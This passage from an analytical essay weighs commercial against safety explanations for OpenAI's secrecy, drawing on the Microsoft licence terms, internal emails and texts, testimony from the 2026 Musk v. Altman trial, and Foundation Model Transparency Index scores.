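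As a nonprofit, OpenAI received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, according to its own figures in Fortune (2024). Its 2017 tax return, included in a list of trial exhibits on TechYes, shows revenue of about $33 million. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had estimated that developing AGI would cost $10 billion. Raising that much at the 2017 rate would have taken about 300 years.

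Costs were also rising steeply. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. As Fortune (2025) explains, Microsoft and other backers were not willing to give billions to charity, so a laboratory that wanted to train the largest models needed investors. OpenAI could have stayed small and studied safety, but its Charter had committed it to working at the cutting edge.

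### How the cap worked

The 2019 structure put a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In August 2018 Altman had sent Musk a term sheet that advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the company might never make a profit. Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, called the proposal a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

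Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion under a 20-fold cap. The investor can receive up to $20 billion, and anything the stake earns beyond that goes to the nonprofit.

| Earnings on the stake | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |

Until returns reach the $20 billion cap, the investor has the same interest in profit as a shareholder in any other company. If publishing a model cut earnings from $20 billion to $5 billion, the investor would lose $15 billion. But a cut from $50 billion to $30 billion would cost the investor nothing, because the nonprofit would bear the whole loss. The cap weakens investors' interest in secrecy only after enormous success, when the nonprofit also has a financial interest in secrecy.

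Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, made a similar criticism of the cap in an email of 14 July 2019, eight days before the companies announced their deal. The technology news site GeekWire found the email among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. Hood observed that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and wrote, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make far more by selling computing through Azure, its cloud service, than from the investment.

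OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman apparently said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. That fits a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which Musk's lawyer raised while questioning Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella at the 2026 trial. GeekWire reported that the memo projected a return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, or about seven times as much. A footnote added 20% a year from 2025, enough to double the return in four years.

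The October 2025 restructuring removed Microsoft's profit cap. Earlier that year, Altman had said that capped profits made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, as quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

### What Microsoft could use

The licence terms described here come mostly from the two companies' announcements, which only summarise the contracts. Internal emails and memos filed as exhibits fill some of the gaps, but GeekWire cautions that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims, so messages that would help OpenAI may be missing.

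| Date | What Microsoft could use | What was exclusive | Exception for AGI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's technology, under a commercial licence | Supplying OpenAI's cloud computing | Licence covers only "pre-AGI" technology | Announcements and exhibits from Musk's lawsuit |
| September 2020 | GPT-3, in Microsoft's own products | The GPT-3 licence, according to Microsoft | No change announced | Announcements |
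| 2023 | OpenAI's models | Rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and hosting its API | AGI means systems able to earn about $100 billion | Later announcement; press report of investor documents |
| October 2025 | Models and products through 2032; confidential methods until AGI or 2030 | The same rights, until AGI | A panel must confirm AGI; licence also covers later models | Announcement |
| April 2026 | Models and products through 2032 | Nothing in the licence | Removed | Announcement |

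The 2019 terms seem to have left OpenAI free to publish. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and Microsoft (2019) called itself only OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising new technology. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 less than four months after the deal, and in 2020 it published much of how it had built GPT-3.

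Microsoft did gain power over the company, because it had supplied 85% of the partnership's capital, which gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions". An OpenAI memo of June 2019 listed as examples changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. These concern ownership and money, so a decision to publish a model wouldn't obviously count.

The GPT-3 deal came closer to restricting what OpenAI could publish. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model, although OpenAI would continue to offer it through the API. Musk called the deal "the opposite of open". Altman texted him in October that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy for its own products but kept the "autonomy to release our work ourselves". His example was access to the paid API, so it's unclear from the text whether OpenAI could still have published the weights.

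### Why published weights undercut an exclusive licence

An exclusive licence is valuable because competitors can't offer the same thing. If OpenAI had put GPT-3's weights online for anyone to use, Amazon and Google could have run the model on their own clouds, and competition would have pushed the price towards the cost of the computing. OpenAI could have published the weights under terms that banned commercial use. Large companies would probably have obeyed, but they could still have studied the model to improve their own.

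Publishing a model's training methods does less immediate damage to the value of an exclusive licence than releasing its weights, because a rival still has to pay to train its own version. A company protecting such a licence might therefore describe the methods but withhold the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

In early 2018, before Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's Azure, feared that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and "land with some big new innovation that is shared with our competition", according to Sherwood News. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had licensed the operating system for its personal computers from Microsoft, which then sold it to IBM's competitors.

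The best contractual evidence about secrecy comes from October 2025, when OpenAI announced changes to its agreement with Microsoft. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) said that OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". The word "now" suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases, or at least hadn't clearly allowed them. But OpenAI had released gpt-oss twelve weeks earlier, so Microsoft may have agreed to that release separately. The news report *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* described the clause as codifying releases like gpt-oss, which would make it less of a change.

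If the old contract did forbid open-weight releases, OpenAI couldn't have made one on its own, even if everyone there had thought it safe. OpenAI didn't define the "requisite capability criteria" in the announcement. They could be meant to limit danger or to protect the models that Microsoft sells.

The same agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research, defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". OpenAI wrote that these rights would "remain", so Microsoft presumably had them already. Access to a confidential method is worth much less once the method is public, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its methods secret as well as its weights. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had promised Microsoft to do so.

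### The exception for AGI

Under the older terms, Microsoft would lose access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. This looks like a safety measure, since it would have kept the most powerful systems from a business partner. But the Charter's definition of AGI was hard to apply in a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to make the definition more concrete.

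The 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. Press reports of documents that OpenAI gave investors put that maximum at about $100 billion. Under this definition, Microsoft's licence would still have covered a dangerous system that couldn't make that much, so the exception for AGI had become much better at protecting investors' returns than at keeping dangerous technology out of commercial use.

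The companies added the expert panel in October 2025. In February 2026, Microsoft still described its licence as exclusive. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that the licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applied.

Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive in April 2026, which allows a rough test of whether the exclusive licence had kept OpenAI's best models private. If it had, OpenAI might have become more open afterwards. Six months later, OpenAI published its mathematics results but kept the model that produced them private. Exclusivity for Microsoft therefore can't have been necessary for OpenAI to keep a model private. Other commercial motives could still explain the decision, since OpenAI had products to sell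 and shareholders to satisfy.

### The $100 million target

When it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI said it was focusing on new technology instead of commercial products. It hoped to work out how to create a return for investors "only once we've created safe AGI". That July it said building a product would change its focus, so it would license technology to Microsoft instead, but it launched a product in June 2020.

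The pressure grew with each investment. During negotiations in February 2021, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion the next month, but Microsoft did not disclose it until January 2023.

By 2022 OpenAI had a revenue target of $100 million. Mira Murati, then vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that it was the most-cited goal inside the company that year. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach the target to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed in her deposition that Altman had told her the goal was important for continued funding from Microsoft.

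Musk's lawyers filed the deposition, but Murati wrote the notes at the time. The notes are good evidence that OpenAI's staff thought about revenue a great deal, but weaker evidence of what Microsoft demanded, because she heard that from Altman. The target gave OpenAI a strong reason to keep its best models private, since much of its income depended on customers being unable to get them elsewhere. A company that wanted to prevent misuse would also have kept them private, so the target alone doesn't prove that OpenAI would otherwise have published them.

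### Kevin Scott's email

On 7 March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and others about OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he wrote. He couldn't imagine that they had "funded an open effort to concentrate ML [machine learning] talent" so that someone could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

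Scott wrote this email sixteen months before Microsoft invested and eight years before the trial, so he had little reason to choose his words for a court. OpenAI was pitching commercial plans to Microsoft, and Scott, an experienced technology executive, immediately saw the conflict between openness and profit. He expected the result to be closed, but it is unclear from the email whether OpenAI had told him so or he assumed that a for-profit AI company would keep its technology to itself.

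Scott testified in May 2026, when Microsoft was a defendant accused of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. GeekWire reported him as saying that he had only been asking whether OpenAI was able to pursue the plans at all. Both companies were behind Google in AI, OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google, and he worried that the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member.

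Later in 2018 Scott had dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. He learned there that Hoffman was investing in the for-profit and joining the nonprofit's board, and that OpenAI was raising $500 million under a capped-profit structure. He found the structure "surprising and interesting" because he had never seen one before.

This plausibly explains his question about donors, although he had used the plural. It doesn't explain the contrast between "open" and "closed". Scott testified that when he wrote the email, he didn't know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet", and Scott confirmed that he had received it. He may have forgotten it after eight years,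 but his original email is better evidence of what he thought in 2018 than his testimony.

Before the trial, the judge found "considerable evidence" for a jury to weigh on what Microsoft knew, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict didn't settle what Microsoft knew or whether OpenAI had betrayed its donors.

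### Testing the order of events

Because companies negotiate deals long before they sign them, the relevant dates are those of the first pitches and drafts.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sutskever proposes that OpenAI become less open later | Openness |
| August 2017 | OpenAI's program beats one of the world's best *Dota 2* players one-on-one | Capability |
| By January 2018 | Altman offers Microsoft technology in return for sponsorship | Money |
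| 7 March 2018 | Scott comments on OpenAI's commercial plans | Money |
| 9 April 2018 | OpenAI predicts in its Charter that it will publish less | Openness |
| Mid-2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1 | Capability |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk the for-profit's term sheet | Money |
| 19 September 2018 | OpenAI registers the for-profit partnership in Delaware | Money |
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model | Capability and openness |

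The commercial explanation can't account for the original idea of becoming less open, because Sutskever proposed it more than three years before Microsoft invested.

OpenAI was already seeking commercial backers by the time of the Charter. According to a Microsoft executive's email quoted by TechYes, Altman had made "an open offer to share their technology and IP" in exchange for more support for the *Dota* project. OpenAI was publishing its work at the time, so Microsoft would have gained little from the offer unless it included something extra, such as unpublished work, earlier access or help from OpenAI's researchers. The commercial plans that Scott described came next, a month before the Charter.

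The last capability milestone before the Charter was the *Dota* win eight months earlier. Musk had called that win the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, meaning a restructuring to raise money, so it could have prompted both the search for investors and a new concern about safety. The commercial talks were closer in time to the Charter, which is slight evidence that they influenced when OpenAI made its prediction. The prediction itself followed reasoning that Sutskever had set out two years earlier.

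The order of events is less helpful for GPT-2, because it fits both the commercial and the safety explanations. OpenAI had registered the for-profit partnership five months before it withheld the model, so it was already raising money. It also had a new model that wrote far more convincingly than its predecessors.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2's full weights in November 2019, after Microsoft had invested, is more informative. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 mainly to attract investors, it might have kept the model private even after Microsoft became one. But it had little to lose by then, so the release counts only moderately against the commercial explanation.

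In later years, Microsoft's investment and the capabilities of OpenAI's models, the two possible causes of its secrecy, grew together. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights after Microsoft had invested, but GPT-3 was also far more capable than GPT-2. OpenAI stopped describing its methods in March 2023 with GPT-4, its most capable model yet, two months after Microsoft invested $10 billion. The dates show that Microsoft's money didn't prompt the plan to become less open, but it could still have been a reason for any of the restrictions OpenAI imposed.

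### Does the need for capital explain secrecy?

OpenAI replies that its mission required computing power that only commercial capital could pay for. Altman told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise". Nadella testified that Microsoft took the risk "when no one else was willing", according to California Insider. Both men were defending their own deal, but Musk, who had strong reason to disagree by the time of the trial, had himself told OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed billions of dollars a year.

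The argument convincingly explains why OpenAI raised money. It also explains secrecy only if investors would not have paid without something exclusive, and in 2019 that was only partly true of Microsoft. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) discussed how the ambition of OpenAI and Google's laboratories was driving the design of data centres, chips and networks. Scott was alarmed at how far Google had pulled ahead of Microsoft in training models. He wanted a customer whose demands on Azure would show Microsoft what to build, and Hood expected Azure to be the main source of revenue. Microsoft could have had much of this even if OpenAI had published every model, because OpenAI would still have needed Azure to train them.

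Microsoft's investment became a more plausible motive for secrecy as Microsoft began to depend on the models themselves. It licensed GPT-3 for its own products in 2020. Nadella testified that by the time of the $10 billion investment, Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and wanted to be sure of access to the results. By then OpenAI also had a revenue target. Publishing the weights would have reduced the value of both companies' products, so an investor in 2022 had much more reason to care about secrecy than Microsoft had in 2019.

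OpenAI's reply can therefore explain why it kept GPT-3's weights private, and perhaps why it hid GPT-4's methods, but only by treating the commercial motive as part of the cause. If OpenAI withheld its models because investors would otherwise not have paid for the next ones, then its need for their money contributed to the secrecy, even if its leaders wanted the money only for the mission. This defence differs from the claim that the models were too dangerous to publish, because it would apply equally to a perfectly safe model.

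## Messages from 2022 and sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman

In the autumn of 2022, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's $10 billion investment, its leaders were discussing whether to give a language model away. In an email on 1 October, Altman told the board that he wanted to create a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it "soon, before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI, the startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had published that model's weights in August for anyone to download. The email came out through Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) published the passage.

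Altman thought such a release would deter other developers from publishing similarly capable models. He also thought it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Investors are unlikely to fund a startup's model if customers can get a similar one free from OpenAI. OpenAI might have lost some sales of GPT-3, but it had a much better model on the way. Helen Toner, then a board member, testified that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer, according to Heath's (2026) Verge column on the unsealed evidence, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

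The published passage contains only competitive reasons for the plan. Altman was writing privately to the directors of a nonprofit, who were supposed to put its mission first and would presumably have welcomed a safety reason. He had kept sensitive subjects out of email before, but he evidently saw nothing to hide in this plan. The passage is short, however, and Altman mentioned "extensive discussions" about open source in which someone may well have raised safety.

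### Texts about hurting a rival

Heath also quotes texts from 2022 in which Sutskever and Murati discussed open source. Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating it as a "side show" and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to set standards for the growing number of developers and get OpenAI's technology to as many people as possible. In the long term, she wrote, this would "maximize our chance of maintaining lead, reducing competition". But she wrote that rushing out a release within a couple of weeks, because Stability was about to open-source something similar, was "not in line at all with my motivations".

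Heath gives no exact date for the exchange, so it may concern a different model from the one in Altman's email. Murati saw less competition as a benefit, but she didn't want a rival's timetable to determine OpenAI's.

Sutskever's text is more surprising, because in it he complained that OpenAI didn't use open source aggressively enough. In 2016 he had argued for becoming less open on safety grounds, and in March 2023 he would predict that everyone would soon see open-sourcing AI as unwise. These positions are compatible if he thought weak models were harmless and strong ones dangerous. In that case, safety limited what OpenAI could release, and competition influenced what it did within that limit.

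OpenAI's leaders were also considering a more direct way to restrict rivals' funding. In October 2022 they discussed Reid Hoffman, an early backer and director of OpenAI who had co-founded a competing laboratory called Inflection. Altman thought OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to invest in competitors. Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, whether he would take part in a share sale on that condition. These discussions suggest that Altman's remark about funding was serious.

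### From releasing a model to withholding one

Altman's email is about a model he wanted to open, so it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's secrecy. If giving away a model like GPT-3 would leave startups with less to sell, giving away GPT-4 would leave OpenAI with less to sell and give the startups an excellent model to build on. Anyone who had noticed the effect on startups would probably have noticed this too. OpenAI's leaders therefore probably considered competition when they withheld GPT-4's details five months later, as Sutskever said at the time.

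The strength of this inference depends on whether the same thinking governed both kinds of decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance it did. If so, a company with a purely commercial motive for secrecy has a 10% chance of producing such an email, and a company with a purely safety-based motive has a 1% chance. If OpenAI decided what to withhold on separate grounds, the chance is 5% under either motive.

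| | Chance of the email if secrecy was commercial | Chance of the email if secrecy was for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Same thinking behind releasing and withholding | 10% | 1% |
| Separate thinking | 5% | 5% |
| Average of the two | 7.5% | 3% |

The averages give a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which raises the probability of a commercial motive from 50% to about 71%. If we were certain that the same thinking governed both, the probability would rise to 91%.

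The proposal also fits a policy of opening weak models and closing strong ones for safety. GPT-3 was more than two years old, and Altman was not proposing to release anything like GPT-4. A company could fear criminal use of its best model and still release an old one to hinder its competitors.

The email is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation for withholding GPT-3, which partly cited the risk of misuse and the model's size. Altman now wanted to release a model of similar ability that people could run at home, where OpenAI couldn't monitor its use. He may have decided, after two years of watching customers use GPT-3, that the danger was small, but that wouldn't explain the hurry, which he attributed to Stability.

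Discouraging other releases could itself be a safety measure, though a weak one against misuse. Once criminals can download OpenAI's model, a similar one from Stability adds little to what they can do. The measure makes more sense if the aim was to stop Stability from raising enough money to release a stronger model later.

That reading is close to the lead-keeping motive. A company that thought the world would be safer with fewer AI laboratories might try to deprive new ones of money. In February 2023 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had ensured that nobody, including Google, was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI". He was trying to placate an angry former donor, but the remark echoed his 2015 argument for putting AI in many hands. His 2022 plan conflicted with that argument because it would have left AI in fewer hands. Perhaps he wanted only enough competition to check Google, which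 would also have suited OpenAI.

The company didn't carry out the plan. It released ChatGPT that November, and its next open-weight language model was gpt-oss in 2025. The published messages don't include the company's reason for not following through. The board may have objected, someone may have raised a safety problem, or ChatGPT's success may have made a free model look like a bad idea. The email is therefore better evidence of how Altman thought than of how OpenAI made its final decisions.

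Altman had consulted the board about giving away an old model, but he did not tell it about ChatGPT in advance. Tasha McCauley, another former director, confirmed in her deposition that this was one reason the board fired him in November 2023. She also confirmed that he had wrongly told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that he testified at the trial that he hadn't been trying to deceive the directors and regretted the "misunderstandings". Fear of misuse is no reason to keep a product launch from a company's own board. Concern about competition might be a reason, since Hoffman had founded a rival, but OpenAI may also not have expected ChatGPT to matter much.

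### What witnesses said about openness

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk testified that he had given OpenAI his money, time and reputation because it was a nonprofit with an open source mission.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt confronted Musk with his 2016 "Yup" in reply to Sutskever's proposal to become less open as AI advanced. Savitt then asked whether Musk's own company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok models. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Savitt also asked why Musk had signed a 2023 public letter calling for a pause in developing giant AI models without disclosing that he was about to incorporate xAI. Musk called it "just an open, non-binding letter".

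These exchanges damaged Musk's credibility, but he could be a hypocrite and still be right about OpenAI. His answer about Grok slightly supports the commercial explanation. If he kept his own best models closed while suing a competitor over openness, the pressure to do so is probably strong. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Musk also says he fears AI and may have kept the models closed for safety.

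Savitt asked Brockman whether OpenAI had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there. Brockman answered "No", and then agreed that it open-sources some today. His "No" is hard to reconcile with the Charter, which OpenAI issued two months after Musk left and in which it said it released most of its AI research. It also conflicts with Horvitz's email telling colleagues at Microsoft that OpenAI had been sharing its work openly. Brockman may have meant something narrow by "technology", or KTVU's reporter, who was posting notes throughout the day, may have missed a qualification. The answer suited the defence, because if OpenAI had never open-sourced its technology while Musk was there, he could hardly accuse it of abandoning the practice.

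Brockman also accused Musk of wanting secrecy. He said that in 2018 he had disliked the idea of moving OpenAI's work to Tesla, partly because Musk planned to develop AGI there without telling shareholders, who "wouldn't like it". Brockman was a defendant with a stake worth about $30 billion, so he had an incentive to portray Musk this way. Hiding a project from shareholders is also different from refusing to publish a model.

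Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, gave the testimony that best supports the safety explanation. He described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk discussed his departure. As Achiam remembered it, Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared that someone else would misuse it. Achiam and a few colleagues thought a race would be unsafe. They couldn't rule out that a system left running overnight might by morning be clever enough to crack encryption and take over the world. When Achiam challenged Musk, Musk called him a jackass.

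Achiam said his colleagues later gave him a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". It came from Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million, so he has an interest in making the company look principled. The trophy story is harder to dismiss, because Amodei leads a competitor and could have denied it. Achiam's account suggests that some employees took the hard takeoff seriously two months before OpenAI predicted in its Charter that it would publish less. But he was arguing against a race, not for secrecy, and it isn't clear from his testimony how much these employees influenced what OpenAI published.

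Altman testified that Microsoft could commercialise only what OpenAI commercialised itself or with other partners. If OpenAI held some research back for safety, he said, "Microsoft doesn't get that either". A company that withholds research because it is dangerous should be prepared to withhold it from a paying partner too, and by Altman's account the contract allowed this. KTVU's notes include no example of OpenAI doing so.

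The case was about donations, promises and control, and the jury heard little about how dangerous AI might become. When Musk's lawyer asked him for the worst case, Musk answered "that AI kills everyone", and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told him not to make such statements again. Witnesses therefore had few opportunities to explain OpenAI's secrecy in terms of danger, so we can't infer much about its motives from how rarely they did.

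### Removing "open source" from the certificate

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy addressed the charge about open source in her closing argument on 14 May. According to KTVU, the defence said that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate of incorporation to remove "open source", and that it was not open source because it wanted to avoid accelerating competitors' progress.

If KTVU's report is accurate, OpenAI's side gave a competitive reason in court when it could have given a safety one. But KTVU paraphrased the argument in a single confusing sentence, which attributes the explanation to Altman and leaves unclear whether 2022 is when OpenAI amended the certificate or when Altman explained the change. Two longer reports on the closing arguments, Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 12* and Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), don't mention the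 amendment. Bloomberg does report that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused Altman and Brockman of failing to open-source their technology as OpenAI's founding charter required.

Even an exact quotation from Eddy would have been a lawyer's argument, and Gonzalez Rogers had told the jury that lawyers' statements aren't facts. Eddy was also arguing that Musk had waited too long to sue, so it helped her to stress that OpenAI had made the change in public. The phrase "accelerating competitors" could refer to a commercial worry or a fear of speeding up a dangerous race.

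OpenAI's original certificate only required it to "seek to" open-source technology, so it could already withhold anything dangerous and didn't need to delete the clause for safety. The deletion makes more sense if OpenAI no longer wanted openness to be the default. Its lawyers may also have wanted to remove a sentence that no longer described the company and could be used against it.

OpenAI also changed its mission statement in a similar direction. Willison found that the company's tax return for 2021 replaced its aim to "help the world build safe AI technology" with one to "develop and responsibly deploy" that technology itself. OpenAI presumably finished that return in 2022 or later. If it also amended the certificate in 2022, it dropped two commitments to helping others at about the time Altman was proposing to use openness against Stability. The certificate's date is uncertain, so this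 pattern is suggestive at best.

### Why the verdict left the question open

Gonzalez Rogers had sent the case to trial in January 2026. A judge at that stage considers only whether a reasonable jury could side with the person suing, so her ruling meant that the facts were genuinely in dispute, not that Musk was probably right. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes her as saying that the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify".

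Musk's fraud claim came closest to the question of motive, because he would have had to prove that OpenAI's founders made promises they didn't intend to keep. He dropped it on 25 April, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. His two remaining claims were that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by using his donations for a purpose other than the one he intended, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. A jury could have agreed with him on both without deciding why OpenAI withheld GPT-4.

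On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026).

The parties disputed when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had grounds to sue. He testified that he gradually lost confidence in Altman and his colleagues and concluded only in late 2022 that "these guys are betraying their promise", PBS reported. Molo said Musk had accepted Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments because its returns were capped and the amounts seemed reasonable. The third deal was much larger and gave Microsoft wider rights to OpenAI's technology.

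Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, told the jury that the claim against his client was too late if Musk should have known about it before 14 November 2021. As evidence that Musk should have known, Cohen cited a tweet from September 2020, the month Microsoft licensed GPT-3, in which Musk said that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI.

The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, saying that substantial evidence supported the verdict. According to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*, Savitt insisted to reporters that the ruling was substantive, not technical. It was substantive in that the jury had weighed evidence about what Musk knew, but that evidence was not about OpenAI's state of mind.

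Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the decision created "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). News outlets do not appear to have reported any ruling on an appeal by early December 2026. If he won an appeal on the time limits, the courts might have to consider his two remaining claims, but they could still resolve both without deciding why OpenAI keeps its models private.

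## What is withheld, measured and compared with other AI companies

A company that keeps secrets to prevent harm should mostly withhold things that could help someone do harm. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have recorded what OpenAI and its competitors disclose. Their records help test whether OpenAI's secrecy fits that pattern, and whether companies with other structures behave differently.

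### How the transparency index works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) uses 100 yes-or-no questions to score companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The questions cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks; and how people use it. A company earns a point for each question on which it discloses enough detail. The index scores each company on its most important model, which for OpenAI was GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning model o3 in 2025.

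Two researchers score every item separately, settle any disagreements and send the result to the company, which can dispute it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, reports that the researchers agreed 89.4% of the time.

| Score out of 100 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
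| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Number of companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Changes in method make scores from different years hard to compare. In 2023 the researchers used only information that companies had made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, so a company could earn points by revealing something new, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported that the average score had risen from 37 to 58. In 2025 they rewrote most of the questions, made many of them stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also scored six companies that hadn't submitted reports. OpenAI submitted one, but the share of contacted companies that agreed to do so fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation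 Models.

Stricter questions, rather than a sharp turn towards secrecy, probably account for much of OpenAI's 14-point drop in 2025, since the average dropped by 17 points. OpenAI had fallen behind the average a year earlier, going from 11 points above it in 2023 to 9 points below it in 2024, even though its own score rose by a point. Other companies had used the new procedure to disclose much more, which OpenAI mostly had not done.

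Some changes in what OpenAI discloses don't depend on the scoring. In 2024 it named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a supplier. For GPT-4, it also explained how it used warnings, suspensions and bans to enforce its usage rules. It said much less about enforcement for o3. Publishing enforcement details might help someone evade the rules, but naming a cloud company is unlikely to help a criminal.

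The index is a poor measure of secrecy about weights. Publishing them earns one point, the same as publishing how much water training used. Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored only 26 although anyone could download it.

### What OpenAI left out for o3

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the result for o3 question by question. OpenAI missed 33 of the 34 points for resources, 17 of the 30 for the model and 15 of the 36 for its use. It earned its only point for resources by naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it.

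The table sorts the 50 points that OpenAI missed on resources and the model by danger, judged by who would benefit most from the information. The index's researchers didn't sort the questions this way.

| Who would benefit most | Points missed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to misuse a model | 3 | Weights; the code and prompts for repeating tests of risks and safeguards |
| Developers who want to build a similar model | 22 | Architecture, training code, data processing, amount of computing power |
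| Critics, people with legal claims, customers, and rivals interested in the business | 25 | Data sources and licence fees, data workers' pay, energy, water, total cost |

The last group is the largest. It also includes at least ten of the 15 points that OpenAI missed on the model's use, because they concern how much people use the model, who uses it and for what. There is no obvious safety reason to withhold what a company pays the people who write its training data.

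The middle group is the most debatable. Knowing o3's architecture wouldn't help a spammer, but it might help the unscrupulous developer with overwhelming hardware whom Sutskever described in 2016. Anyone who thinks such developers are the main danger could count all 22 points as safety-related, which would split the table 25 to 25. But a commercial rival would also want to know these 22 points most.

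Some items in the last group could move as well. Google told the index's researchers that revealing data sources could lead to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading text where a developer is likely to collect it. Energy figures can also reveal how much computing a developer used. In Stanford CRFM's example of a good answer, a developer estimates its energy use by dividing the amount of computing by a fixed number, so a competitor could reverse the calculation. Carbon and water figures can be reversed in the same way.

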